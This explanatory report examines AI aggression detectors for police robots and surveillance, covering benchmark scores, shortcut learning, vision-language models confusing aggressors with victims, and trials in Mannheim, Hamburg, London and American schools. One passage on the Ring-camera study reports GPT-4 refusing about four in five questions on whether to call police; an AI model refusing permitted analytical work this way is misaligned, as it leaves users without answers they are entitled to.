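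Newer systems still score well below 99 per cent. *AViS-Mamba* (2026) combines video with sound and reaches 75.74 per cent on DVD clips whose sound belongs to the scene. The best models in *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition* (2026) score 0.783 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, a big improvement on the competition baseline's 0.640.

Senadeera and colleagues attribute the difficulty of DVD to its variety, its uneven classes and the varying length of its clips. Another likely reason is that each long video supplies both violent and harmless clips, so the street, the camera and the picture quality give a detector little help in telling them apart. If this is right, some of the 99.75 per cent score on the YouTube clips comes from cues other than the fight.

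Even DVD leaves out many of the ambiguous cases a robot would meet in the park. Its makers gave annotators guidance on playful gestures, but they had already discarded videos in which the violence was unclear, and they kept only labels on which at least three of four annotators agreed. This is sensible for producing clean training data, but a robot would need help with the bouts that divide annotators, and the score doesn't measure how the detector handles them.

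### The same detectors on unfamiliar footage

Scores fall sharply when the test videos come from somewhere new. Coşkun and colleagues trained small detectors on one collection and tested them on two others. Besides the two collections of fights already described, they used SCVD, which consists of footage in the style of city surveillance cameras. One of their models got these shares of clips right:

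| Trained on | New clips from the same collection | Clips from the other two collections |
|---|---|---|
| SCVD | 99.4% | 63.6% and 62.7% |
| RWF-2000 | 82.8% | 67.9% and 69.7% |
| Real-Life Violence Situations | 96.7% | 63.2% and 60.9% |

Training on two collections and testing on the third helped somewhat, giving results between about 67 and 79 per cent. A larger model might transfer better, since Coşkun and colleagues used a light network meant for cheap hardware. Still, training on the collections with the highest scores on their own clips gave the worst results on other collections, so a buyer who chooses a product by its headline accuracy could pick the wrong one.

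Ciampi and colleagues had found the same weakness on their bus. Their best detector, trained on 300 clips from surveillance cameras, classified 76 per cent of the bus clips correctly. It missed 42 per cent of the violent clips and raised false alarms on 6 per cent of the harmless ones. When they trained the same network on RWF-2000, it raised false alarms on about 0.4 per cent of the harmless clips but missed 83 per cent of the violent ones.

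These models date from 2022, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. A detector can have a low false-alarm rate because it rarely raises an alarm. The harmless passengers on the bus were sitting, standing or walking, so the 0.4 per cent rate is a poor guide to how often the detector would mistake a game for a fight in a school or park.

### What the scores measure

Falling scores on new footage suggest that detectors rely partly on the look of the footage they were trained on. This is called shortcut learning, where a model relies on a feature that happens to go with the right answer in its data but has nothing to do with the event. The model in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) may be an example. It sorts clips into fights, vandalism and normal behaviour with 94.33 per cent accuracy. It mostly confuses fights with normal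 behaviour, and the clips of both come from RWF-2000. The vandalism clips come from a different source, and the model confuses them with the others in under 1 per cent of cases. This could be because vandalism looks different, or because the model is recognising the source.

Ganesh's August 2026 study tests for this directly, though Ganesh originally set out to find whether detailed body pose helps a detector more than the seven box measurements do. Ganesh took all 15 test videos of abuse, arrest, assault and fighting from UCF-Crime, a standard surveillance dataset, and 150 normal ones. Ganesh then compared five ways of describing the people in them, using the same tracker and the same divisions of the data for each. One used the boxes and four used body joints, including a small network that learned its own description from the raw joint positions.

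The measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen violent video gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. With a simple classifier, the boxes scored 0.724 and the three hand-designed pose descriptions scored between 0.580 and 0.643. With the full temporal network, the boxes scored 0.684 and the same three descriptions scored between 0.597 and 0.632. The learned description scored 0.631.

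So body pose added nothing over coarse geometry, though only one of the differences was statistically clear, and 15 violent videos are too few to rule out a small benefit. Ganesh also kept the networks small so that a richer description wouldn't score higher just because it came with a bigger model. A large network designed for skeletons might do better. Still, the result shows that adding joints doesn't guarantee a better detector, even though joints seem much closer to what matters in a fight.

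Then Ganesh replaced the measurements with images. An existing vision model turned either the area around the tracked people or the whole frame into features. On UCF-Crime, the area around people scored 0.892 and the whole frame 0.907, both far higher than the score for the boxes. On XD-Violence, a larger dataset with 137 violent and 299 normal videos, the whole frame did clearly better, scoring 0.959 compared with 0.924 for the area around people.

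This is odd because cutting away the background should help a detector that recognises the fight, or at least do no harm. (In *Vi-SAFE*, finding and cropping the people raised accuracy on RWF-2000 from 77 to 88 per cent, so the effect depends on the dataset and the model.) Ganesh suspected that the detector was using the background to tell which clips showed fights.

To check, Ganesh cut every violent video off at the moment when, according to the dataset's labels, the violence began. The remaining footage kept the label "violent", although nothing violent had happened in it yet. If a detector relied on the violence, its AUC should now drop to about 0.5. The study reports how much of the advantage over guessing was left:

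share retained = (AUC before the violence − 0.5) / (AUC for the full video − 0.5).

For example, if the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.80, the detector's lead over chance (0.50) would shrink from 0.40 to 0.30, so it would have kept 75 per cent of that lead. Cutting also makes the violent videos shorter, and a detector could use length to identify them, so Ganesh shortened the normal ones to match. On XD-Violence, this control lowered the share kept for whole frames from 98 to 70 per cent.

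Between 39 and 91 per cent of the above-chance separation remained in footage from before anything had happened, depending on the dataset, the description and the classifier. UCF-Crime was worse, at 70 to 91 per cent, than XD-Violence, at 39 to 71 per cent, where the makers had matched the backgrounds of violent and non-violent videos. Even the seven box measurements kept at least 39 per cent of their above-chance separation.

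Some of the clues were obvious. In one video, a title card naming what the viewer was about to see stayed on screen until the fight began. In another, a platform's watermark appeared in every frame, including 39 seconds without any violence. The normal surveillance videos had neither, so a detector could use such marks to get the right answer without any information about the people.

The detector may have reacted partly to real warning signs. People may argue, square up or rush towards each other before the first blow, and a good early-warning system should react to that. The labels could also mark the start of a fight too late. Ganesh inspected ten of the videos with the least footage before the marked start and found one in which the fight was already under way, while most showed no visible violence or build-up. The title card and watermark account for only some of the effect, and differences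 in viewpoint, compression or type of scene may account for more. The study doesn't show how much of the 39 to 91 per cent comes from irrelevant cues like these and how much from real signs of a coming fight.

Either way, the finding weakens the case for using these scores to choose a robot's detector. The robot films everything with the same camera, in the same park, without title cards, so the detector would lose whatever part of its score depended on the source of the video.

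Even a detector that ignored shortcuts such as watermarks and recognised every real fight could also flag every wrestling match, because its training included none labelled "harmless". But a detector trained with enough hugs and high fives may have learned something about gentleness that carries over to play fighting. None of the studies described here reports how often its system flags play fights, so their results don't show which of these happens.

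### What a fair test would contain

A fair test would take its fight clips and harmless clips from the same cameras and places, as VioPeru does. The harmless clips would include many play fights, as well as hugs, people helping someone up after a fall, and a bystander pulling two others apart. The recordings should come from a moving camera at the robot's height, because different things are blocked from view on a lamp post. The testers would also have to keep all footage from some parks out of the training data to find out whether the detector works in a new park.

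Labelling the clips is harder. An annotator watching a silent clip has the same trouble as anyone else in telling play from an attack, and may also have the racial bias that Sagar and Schofield found in schoolboys. Smith, Smees and Pellegrini's work suggests asking the children soon after the bout, though a frightened victim may say it was a game. Bouts on which the children and independent observers disagree should stay in the test under a separate label, so that testers can see whether the detector gives them middling or confident scores.

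Testers would also need to look for shortcuts. If all the play fights took place on grass and all the attacks on concrete, for example, a detector could score well by recognising the ground, and the test wouldn't show whether it could tell play from attack. Ganesh's check is easy to run because it only requires knowing when the violence starts. *VideoNet* (2026), a dataset for recognising actions, uses another check. When choosing its hard negatives, it prompts a language model to look for predictable patterns that would make the answer too easy.

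The results should list missed attacks separately from play fights mistaken for attacks, for clips of different lengths. Five-second clips are a natural choice for comparing the detector with human viewers, and Boulton's playground supervisors are a reasonable first benchmark. Extending the clips by twenty seconds would show whether the detector uses role reversals.

Such a test would have to be large. If a detector watches 300 play fights without a false alarm, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its true false-alarm rate is below about 1 per cent. Play fights are easy to find, but few turn into attacks. At the 1 per cent escalation rate that Smith gives for primary schools, collecting 300 such attacks would mean filming about 30,000 play fights, which helps to explain why researchers hire actors.

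## Telling the aggressor from the victim

A fight detector gives a whole clip a single score. Even if the alarm is correct, the robot has to identify who started the fight, who is defending themselves and who is only trying to separate the others.

A 30-second video from a pedestrian underpass shows why this is a separate problem. As a couple walks past two men loitering by the wall, one of the loiterers hits the man from behind, on the head or neck. The man turns round, and the two square up and exchange words for several seconds. Then the man who was hit knocks his attacker unconscious with one punch, throws the second loiterer to the ground and hits him too, until the person he was walking with pulls him away by the arm. A robot that arrived halfway through would see one man knock down two others, and could easily take him for the aggressor.

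*MAVEN* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this video to demonstrate a system that writes detailed descriptions of events. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a multimodal model from Google, describes the whole video, then each event with its time, then short pieces of the footage. A second model combines these descriptions. The combined description correctly identifies the man from the couple as the victim, even while he is knocking people down. This shows that a 2026 model can tell the aggressor from the victim in such a fight if it has the video from the first blow, but a single example picked for a demonstration can't give an error rate.

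Other models are good at spotting fights but still bad at telling the aggressor from the victim. In *Federated Learning for Video Violence Detection*, Thuau, Haidar and Chelouah (2025) tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that anyone can download, could tell if clips showed a fight. It classified 88.5 per cent of 800 clips correctly. On A³Bench, a test of who does what to whom, the same model scored 37.3 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent on the first test and between 12.5 and 25 per cent on the second, which offers more possible answers. Adjusted for guessing, the model got 77 per cent of the way from chance to a perfect score on the first test, and at most 28 per cent of the way on the second.

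### The A³Bench test

*A³Bench* (Baker, Abdullah and colleagues, November 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether models can tell an aggressor from a victim. Its 2,683 clips come from social media and two standard surveillance datasets. They last 5.75 seconds on average, and 449 of them show no aggression. Four annotators noted the type of attack, such as a punch or a shove, and described the aggressor, the victim and any bystanders by their clothes. The annotators disagreed about who was attacking whom in fewer than 5 per cent of the clips they cross-checked. If they could not settle a role, they left it blank.

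From these notes the team made 15,004 multiple-choice questions at three levels. The examples here are adapted to the park:

| Level | Example | Average score of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (one fact) | Who is the aggressor? | 44.1% |
| Compound (two facts together) | Who is the aggressor, and what is he doing? | 35.5% |
| Detailed (the whole event) | Who did what to whom? | 27.3% |

Many of the wrong answers are plausible because they swap the aggressor and the victim or replace one of them with a bystander. A model that detects only that the boy in the red shirt is part of the fight will often choose one of these.

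Baker and colleagues tested 17 model configurations, a few of which used the same model with different instructions. The best, Qwen3-VL-8B, got 46.96 per cent right. OpenAI's GPT 5.1, the only closed commercial model, got 41.3 per cent. Thirty-four people answered 170 of the questions and got 83.5 per cent right. With so few answers, the human figure could be about six points too high or too low, but people would still be far ahead of the best model.

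Some of the gap may come from how few frames the models received. In the main test, Qwen3-VL-8B received eight frames per clip, and doubling this to 16 raised its score to 51.3 per cent. It still scored 40.9 per cent with a single frame from the middle of the clip, which may show whose fist is raised but can't show who moved first. The model could therefore get most of its correct answers from a still picture.

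### Too many aggressors

When the models get a person's role wrong, they tend to label that person an aggressor. When Baker and colleagues asked which role a particular person had, the models on average labelled 37 per cent of victims and 32 per cent of bystanders as aggressors. If the two errors are independent, the chance that a model mislabels at least one person this way in a scene with one victim and one bystander is 1 − 0.63 × 0.68, or about 57 per cent. A robot that mistook a victim for an aggressor could order a child to stop defending himself.

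Baker and colleagues suggest that models treat being prominent or close to the action as a sign of aggression. If so, a sister who kneels beside the two wrestlers to separate them would be at particular risk of being mistaken for an aggressor, because she is as close to the action as they are.

The models also correctly identified 51 per cent of female victims and 40 per cent of male ones, although they identified male and female aggressors about equally well. The clips with female victims may have been easier, for example because the two people looked less alike. If the clips don't explain the gap, a robot would be more likely to overlook a boy being beaten than a girl.

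The models also misjudged harmless clips. The team asked four of the stronger models to say in their own words whether the behaviour in a clip was socially appropriate. Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 89.8 per cent of the aggressive clips but only 40.9 per cent of the harmless ones, so it wrongly judged the behaviour inappropriate in more than half of the harmless clips. The other three got between 55 and 66 per cent of the harmless clips right, where guessing would get 50.

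The question may have caused some of these errors, because behaviour can be inappropriate without being aggressive, as when two children roll around on the floor of a shop. On the multiple-choice questions, the models did better on harmless clips (51 per cent) than on aggressive ones (38 per cent), and Ovis2.5-9B reached 74 per cent. So the number of false accusations depends heavily on what the operator or programmer asks. Neither set of scores separates play fights from other harmless clips.

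An earlier study from the same university offers a likely reason for the false accusations. Abdullah, Azad and Rawat (2026), in *Learning to Deny*, collected videos in which the setting suggests an action that never happens, such as players dribbling on a basketball court without a dunk. Most of the 20 or so models they tested recognised more than 90 per cent of actions that did take place. When the action was missing, most were right only 20 to 35 per cent of the time, and the best reached 51.5 per cent. The models seem to infer an action from its usual surroundings, and two children on the ground with others standing around them look like the usual scene of a fight.

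### Role-graph prompting

Baker and colleagues tried to reduce role errors by giving the models a fixed procedure, which they call role-graph prompting. Before answering, the model has to:

1. list everyone in the video and describe their clothes
2. decide for each person whether they are in physical contact with someone else, and label anyone who isn't a bystander
3. decide whether each of the others is initiating the contact (an aggressor) or receiving it (a victim)
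4. use these roles to name the action.

This helped five of the six models tested and raised the average score from 42.5 to 45.3 per cent. Ovis2.5-9B gained the most, rising from 43.2 to 50.3 per cent, while GPT 5.1 lost almost a point. Gains were larger on the detailed questions, where Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 35 to 43 per cent. Other kinds of extra reasoning would not necessarily have helped, since the "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored more than seven points below the ordinary one.

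But the procedure has a serious flaw for a police robot. A victim who punches back initiates contact, so step 3 can turn him into an aggressor. The woman in the underpass who grabs her companion's arm can't be a bystander, because she is in contact with him, and the procedure has no role for someone breaking up a fight. It would also sort two happily wrestling children into an aggressor and a victim, because no step tests whether the contact is hostile. The reported gains combine aggressive and harmless clips, so they don't show how often this happened.

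The annotators used the same three roles, so a model could score perfectly on A³Bench without being able to recognise self-defence. Short clips make this worse, because they can omit how a fight began. A six-second clip of the knockout in the underpass would leave out the first blow, and a careful annotator might well label the original victim as the aggressor. A test for police use would need roles for defending and for breaking up a fight, a "can't tell" option, and footage that starts before the first contact.

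### Red and blue clothing

Real videos differ in so many ways that it is hard to know why a model fails. Benschop, Dauwels and van Gemert, of Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, avoided this problem by making their own videos for *Assessing Situational and Spatial Awareness of VLMs with Synthetically Generated Video* (January 2026). They used a game engine to place two characters in a street for four seconds, then changed one thing at a time, such as whether the characters were fighting, dancing or standing still. A model couldn't succeed by recognising a title card or a particular camera, as some conventional detectors may do.

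In a test of four small open models, NVILA-8B-Video and VideoLLaMA3-7B reliably separated fighting from dancing and standing. Gemma3-4B flagged too many harmless clips as violent, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B called too many fights harmless. However, dancing is fairly easy to tell from fighting. The instructions also listed grappling as violence, along with punching and striking, so a model that followed them correctly would flag every friendly wrestling match.

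In a second experiment, the models had to identify whether the person on the left or the right was attacking. Some often chose the same side even when the attacker changed places. Benschop and colleagues then dressed the left character in red and the right one in blue, and mentioned the colours in the question. The models made fewer mistakes but were still far from reliable. The researchers conclude that many errors came from the words "left" and "right" rather than from a failure to follow the movement.

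A robot's software can easily describe people by their clothing, such as "the boy in the red shirt", and use the same description in its alert to an officer. The description still works if the officer approaches from the other side. Clothing won't help much at a school where everyone wears the same uniform.

### Asking whether to call the police

An older study, *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024), shows what can happen when a model goes straight from a video to a recommendation. The researchers used 928 videos from Amazon Ring home cameras, each showing one person. Human annotators judged that 39 per cent showed a theft or a break-in. The researchers asked GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet two separate questions: "Is there a crime happening?" and "Should the police be called?"

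Gemini never classified a video as showing a crime, while GPT-4 did so in 0.5 per cent of its answers and Claude in 12 per cent. Yet GPT-4 recommended calling the police in 20 per cent of its answers, and the other two in about 45 per cent. Even when the video showed no crime, the rates were 12 per cent for GPT-4, 39 for Gemini and 43 for Claude. These figures leave out GPT-4's refusals, which made up about four in five of its responses to the police question. Zewe (2024), in *AI could lead to inconsistent outcomes in home surveillance*, reports that Jain suspected the companies had restricted their models' answers about crime.

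GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in neighbourhoods with more white residents, even after the researchers allowed for the activity, the time of day and other factors. Nobody had told the models where the videos came from. Darker skin did not make the recommendation more likely. Sagar and Schofield found that schoolboys were biased by the race of the person in view, and someone checking only for that kind of bias would have missed the difference between neighbourhoods.

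All three models are long out of date, and videos of one person can't show whether a model confuses attacker and victim. The study is still a good reason to ask a model what each person is doing before asking what the police should do, and to compare the two answers.

### Stronger models, sound and longer video

Most of the models in these tests are small, and GPT 5.1 dates from 2025, so newer commercial models are probably much better. In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 beat every open model by more than 37 percentage points on 840 hard questions about videos of all kinds. Part of that lead may come from how the researchers chose the questions, since they used two small Qwen models to weed out easy ones. Still, it would be a mistake to treat 47 per cent on A³Bench as the limit of what AI can do.

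No published test of aggressor and victim roles seems to cover the strongest models of late 2026, and general video scores are a poor substitute. Song and colleagues shuffled the frames of the videos in 51 other benchmarks, and the models typically kept 96 per cent of their accuracy. A model can therefore do well on many video tests without following the order of events, which is needed to tell who started a fight. *No Place to Hide* (2026) compared seven stronger models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on pairs of videos with matched backgrounds, and found different trade-offs between robustness and false positives. A robot maker could test its own model on the A³Bench clips and questions, which are public, before putting the robot on patrol.

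Sound and longer clips have been tested better, but on the easier question of whether a security operator would need to look at a clip. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke, 2026), a model given both picture and sound scored 0.968 out of 1 on a measure that penalises misses and false alarms. Most of the 799 clips came from films and online videos, and most of the sample that people checked was clear-cut. The human annotators' instructions gave ambiguous play fighting as an example of when to answer "unsure".

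One annotator relied on sound or speech for 86 per cent of the clips they thought an operator should see, and the other for 94 per cent. Adding detected sounds to software that worked from written observations raised its score by only 0.012. One reason may be that its sound detector was poor at recognising fights and abuse. It registered some violent or alarming sound in 83 per cent of the fights that people had heard, but its most common label was "explosion". It registered such a sound in only 39 per cent of abuse cases. It could easily miss or mislabel a yelp or a slap in the park.

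A model can decide perfectly whether an operator needs to look at a fight without knowing who the aggressor is, because the operator needs to look whoever started it. The operator then has to work out who attacked whom, and would do better with a recording of the minute before the alarm than with a live picture alone. The operator should also be able to replay the recording, because people sometimes remember contact they never saw. Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Another Text Benchmark*, describe an experiment in which viewers often reported seeing a kick or a throw that the researchers had cut out, as long as the rest of the video implied it. An operator who sees a raised fist and then a child on the ground could similarly remember a punch that they didn't see.

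## What happened when detectors were used in public places

Police in two German cities, London's transport authority and some American schools and hospitals have tried aggression detectors on people going about their day. They published far less than laboratory researchers do, and none reported how many real fights the detector missed. No public trial has compared how a detector handles play fights and attacks.

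### Mannheim

The longest trial is in Mannheim, in south-west Germany. In December 2018, police there began a project with the Fraunhofer Society, a German research organisation, to analyse video from cameras in streets and squares. The software turns everyone in view into a stick figure and looks for hitting, kicking and strangling. When it finds any of these, a window is meant to pop up in the control room so that an officer can look at the video and decide whether to send a patrol.

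At first the software flagged so many movements that officers switched it off, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Mannheim, an automated system reports hugs to the police*. Later it flagged hugs as strangling. The two are easy to confuse in stick figures, because in both, one figure has its arms around another's neck. Stick figures have no skin colour, which might prevent the kind of bias that Sagar and Schofield found in schoolboys, but that bias could still affect an officer who opens the video.

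The training data has the same flaw as AIRTLab's clips of actors pulling their punches. Real scuffles were too rare to train on, so Mannheim officers sent Fraunhofer videos of themselves play fighting. A bike shop salesman told AlgorithmWatch that in 2019 he saw plain-clothes officers get out of police vans and stage fights in front of the new cameras. In 2020 the project filmed 136 scripted scenes. By August 2026 the police had made 2,000 and were planning 10,000, according to *10.000 Filme für ein Hallelujah* (Kurz, 2026), a commentary critical of the project. The software also learns from real alarms that staff have confirmed, which should help.

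In December 2023, the interior ministry of Baden-Württemberg, Mannheim's state, described the results as very reliable and robust, but its statement gave no error rate (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Projekt „Intelligente Videoüberwachung“ in Mannheim kurz vor dem Abschluss*, 2023). The ministry said the project used alarms only to improve the software and did not log them in a standard way, so nobody could work out how many had been correct. It also said that the software was not ready for the market and that the police had no experience with it in live operation.

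The ministry did publish figures for the people who watched Mannheim's ordinary video. In the first ten months of 2023, they spotted 552 incidents relevant to the police. Officers went straight to 334 of these, including 185 suspected crimes, and usually arrived within a few minutes. The figures include drunk and helpless people, so they are not a count of fights. They are the Mannheim project's most convincing results, but they reflect the work of human observers.

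By February 2025, Mannheim had connected 40 cameras to the software, according to Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Stand der Umsetzung des intelligenten Videoschutzes* (2025). Alongside the ordinary screens, the control room was running a "black monitor", which stays dark until the software detects something. Staff could use this setup to measure both kinds of error, by counting the alarms that turned out to be harmless and the fights they saw on the ordinary screens while the black monitor stayed dark. The ministry's statement includes neither number.

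The project was meant to last five years, but the ministry extended it to the end of 2026 and promised an evaluation involving scientists for early 2027. Markus Müller, who leads the project for Fraunhofer, blames much of the delay on the pandemic, when his team could not enter the police headquarters even to update the software. The journalist Schwarzbeck (2025) visited the sites after seven years of testing and concluded in *Hier wird die Überwachung getestet, die so viele Städte wollen* that the technology worked badly. The police have not published the figures that could refute that judgment.

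### More than a thousand alarms in Hamburg

There are rough figures for Hamburg, but none for Mannheim. In July 2023, Hamburg police connected the Mannheim software to four cameras on Hansaplatz, a square with a high crime rate, for a three-month test. They did not train the software further because they wanted to know whether software trained in one city would work in another.

Philipp Knopp, a social scientist at Chemnitz University of Technology who studied the test, presented the results at a Berlin state parliament hearing in June 2026. The software raised more than 1,000 alarms that had nothing to do with a crime, according to the transcript (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll*, 2026). Eleven incidents were relevant to the police, and one was a suspected crime. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, put the total at 1,400 alarms. On either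 count, about one alarm in a hundred was useful to the police. Knopp added that the Hamburg police did not consider the figures very valid.

Officers told Knopp's team that the causes of the alarms included hugs that looked like strangling, children kicking footballs, people with prams, and people lying on the ground, many of them homeless. Even sitting with dangling legs could apparently cause an alarm. Prams may have set off alarms because people pushing them stretch out both arms, as they would in a shove.

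Müller told the hearing that the software does not look for "atypical" behaviour, which he doubts anyone could define. It learns only what kicks, blows and strangling look like. But a child playing football also kicks, so the software can correctly detect a kick and still raise an alarm when there is no attack. During the test, officers sorted alarms into three categories: relevant to the police, completely irrelevant and "technically relevant". A kicked football might belong in the last category. Knopp said the test would have been a better measure if the police had defined the categories.

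Hamburg's interior ministry took a much more favourable view. A spokesperson said the benefit, including early detection and rapid intervention, "can be considered a given", according to Aussiedlerbote's *Hamburg*. The evidence for this is the eleven incidents, one of them a dangerous assault. If the alarm brought an officer to the victim sooner, it was a real success. But nobody has reported how many fights the software missed, or whether officers watching the same four cameras would have spotted the incidents anyway.

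The percentages also make false alarms seem more frequent than they were. Between 1,000 and 1,400 alarms in three months is about 11 to 15 a day, or three or four per camera. That is far fewer than the estimated eight an hour for the Peruvian detector. Hamburg's cameras may have had a higher threshold for raising an alarm, which would make the number of missed fights even more important.

Hamburg changed its law to let the police train the software on footage from the square, and planned to continue the trial until September 2026. By November 2025 the system was also running on a second square, Hachmannplatz, according to the OECD's *AI Surveillance Cameras Detect Violent Incidents in Hamburg* (2025). This AI-written summary mentions one detected assault.

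Berlin plans to use similar technology from a different supplier at Kottbusser Tor, a busy junction. Officers there will have to mark every alarm as relevant or irrelevant and record why they did or didn't send a patrol. If Berlin publishes these records, they will show what share of the alarms were correct, but not which fights the system missed, since those fights won't have triggered an alarm.

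### Raised arms at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's Underground, also wanted to detect aggression but dropped that aim before its trial had properly begun. From October 2022 to September 2023, it analysed video from Willesden Green station in north-west London to detect problems ranging from fare dodging to people on the tracks. The software used 24 of the station's cameras, which were about 20 years old, and sent alerts to the supervisors' computer and iPads.

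TfL's *Smart Stations*, its report on the trial, gives the lack of training data as one reason for dropping aggression. The rest of the explanation is redacted in the published copy. The team used "arms raised" instead, because it considered this common in aggressive behaviour. PoliticsHome's *Test tube* calls this a clever workaround that sometimes produced false positives. Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers* (2024), which discusses the same documents, objects that people also raise their arms in frustration or to get someone's attention in a crowd.

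In the park, a detector that relied on raised arms would give false alarms and also miss attacks. Children wrestling for fun often throw their arms up, and a child whose attacker has pinned his wrists to the ground can't raise them.

The system generated 66 alerts for raised arms, including some from simulations in which staff acted out the behaviour to train and test the software. Nobody reported any workplace violence at the station during the trial, so possibly none of the alerts involved an attack, although passengers may have fought without anyone reporting it. Supervisors could mark each alert as valid or invalid, but TfL's report doesn't include their marks for these alerts.

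TfL's other use for the gesture makes more sense. Staff who felt threatened and couldn't reach their radio could raise their arms to alert a supervisor. The software only has to recognise an agreed signal, because the person giving it has already judged the situation. Cogo Guebara had also judged the situation herself when she pushed the button on the robot in Huntington Park.

Children caused false alerts in other parts of the system. The software could not tell an electric scooter from a child's scooter, so the team switched off the scooter alert. It also reported parents and children who went through a ticket gate together as fare dodgers, until the team set it to ignore anyone shorter than the gate. A fight detector that ignored small people would also raise fewer false alarms, but it would miss attacks on children. A later trial at Custom House station in east London dealt with the simpler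 problem of detecting objects on the rails, according to ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms*.

### Microphones in schools

Some aggression detectors use sound instead of video. One is a ceiling microphone that the American company Louroe sells for about $1,000, with software from a Dutch company, Sound Intelligence. In 2019 hundreds of schools, hospitals, banks, shops and prisons around the world were using the software, according to ProPublica's *The Unproven, Invasive Surveillance Technology Schools Are Using to Monitor Students* (2019).

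Dozens of times a second, the software gives the sound an aggression score between 0 and 1, based on qualities other than words or loudness. If the score stays above a chosen threshold for long enough, the device raises an alarm. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, bought one of the microphones and found that it reacted mainly to high, rough, strained voices.

In *Methodology*, Kao and Gillum report testing aggression-detection software with 40 students aged 15 to 18 at two high schools. In about two hours of group recordings, the students played games such as Pictionary, and nobody was aggressive or pretended to be. The software gave 565 false alarms, almost five a minute. Shouts and screams caused 402 of them, loud discussion 75, laughter 43 and cheering 42.

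The students also went into side rooms in pairs, where they acted out angry and frightened scenes, screamed and sang. The laughter and coughing were spontaneous. The software responded as follows:

| Sound | Times recorded | Times it triggered the software | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive scream or shout | 65 | 30 | 46% |
| Other scream or shout | 50 | 17 | 34% |
| Cough | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Laughter | 54 | 16 | 30% |
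| Singing | 16 | 3 | 19% |

The software therefore missed more than half of the aggressive screams, and it reacted to other screams almost as often as to aggressive ones. For play fighting, the most worrying result is that it classified nearly a third of the laughs as aggression, since laughter suggests a game to a human listener. Normal speech also triggered the software 27 times, each time in a girl's voice.

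The aggressive screams were acted, and real ones may sound different. Kao and Gillum call their work an initial exploration and say that the false-alarm rate isn't representative of daily use. Sound Intelligence's chief executive, Derek van der Vorst, suggested that very loud screams in a small room had distorted the recordings. Kao and Gillum repeated the test in a larger space, and the software still missed many screams. The company also suggested that the device might not process the highest frequencies, and that shrieks resemble the cries of babies, which are labeled as harmless in its training data.

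Van der Vorst agreed that the software mistakes rough voices for aggression. He said he "guarantees 100%" that it will sometimes misread innocent behaviour, but he was more worried about missing violence. Some customers were satisfied. A hospital in Fort Myers, Florida, told ProPublica that the software had alerted guards before staff could reach a panic button. The security director of Rock Hill Schools in South Carolina said it had detected real aggression, as well as students loudly wishing their friends a happy birthday. At a primary school in Nevada, the software's only known alarm came when a child bitten by a classmate screamed.

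The most favourable published result also comes from Sound Intelligence's software. The company tested an early version at 11 places in the centre of Groningen, a Dutch city, and compared the detections with police reports of aggression. According to a 2007 study that ProPublica quotes, the results were "so impressive" that several Dutch police departments, the national railway and two prisons considered the device "indispensable". The area was a pub district, which is a hard place to test because people there presumably laugh, sing and shout a lot. Comparing detections with police reports was also a better check than asking whether the customer was happy. But a researcher from the company co-wrote the study, ProPublica gives no error rates from it, and police reports leave out fights that nobody reported. The Groningen result is a good reason to test sound detection again with newer software,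 but it doesn't invalidate the results from the two schools.

### What a false alarm costs

Developers of these systems argue that a false alarm does little harm as long as a person checks it first. Müller compared his software to someone who phones the emergency number. The police receive tens of thousands of mistaken calls, and an officer decides which ones need a patrol. He also defended the alarms about hugs, telling AlgorithmWatch that a stranger might hug someone from behind against their will, so an officer should check.

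The comparison is reasonable up to a point. At Hamburg's rate of 11 to 15 alarms a day, an officer could check them all in a few minutes. If each of Mannheim's 40 cameras raised alarms as often as Hamburg's, the control room would get one every 10 to 13 minutes, which a dedicated team could probably handle. But the software might not save any work. Knopp said Hamburg officers used to watch the Hansaplatz video while doing paperwork, whereas the police now have a control room just for video.

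When someone phones the police, the call-taker can ask whether the two people are laughing, who started it and whether anyone is hurt. An alarm from Müller's software gives the officer a camera number and a location, so the officer has to find out the rest from the video.

Ethan Ace led video testing at IPVM, an American research group that tests surveillance equipment. He told AlgorithmWatch that officers might have an overwhelming number of alerts to review every hour. He also thought that more arrests or police contact "simply for 'kids being kids'" would be a poor use of resources. The workload depends on the detector. Hamburg's four cameras produced less than one alarm an hour, while the school microphone triggered about 280 times an hour during the games.

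Staff at Willesden Green lost interest in alerts even at a moderate rate. Supervisors received an average of 55 a day, of all kinds. They acknowledged just over 60 per cent of them, in some cases hours or days later, and the share fell towards the end of the trial. TfL eventually set the system to acknowledge an alert automatically if nobody had responded within an hour. Many of the unwanted alerts were correct. For example, the software was very good at finding litter, but staff found the constant reports of newspapers and paper cups so frustrating that the team turned them off.

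False alarms can also lead to missed attacks. Valley Hospital in Ridgewood, New Jersey, ran Sound Intelligence's software for three years at a cost of $22,000. Patients with loud voices and cafeteria workers slamming cash registers set it off, so the hospital made it less sensitive. It then failed to react to an agitated man who was screaming and pounding on a desk, and six security officers had to respond. Kao and Gillum explain that lowering the sensitivity raises the score or the length of time needed for an alarm, but doesn't change which sounds the software associates with aggression. Real warnings therefore become less likely along with false alarms. The hospital's security chief decided to phase the software out.

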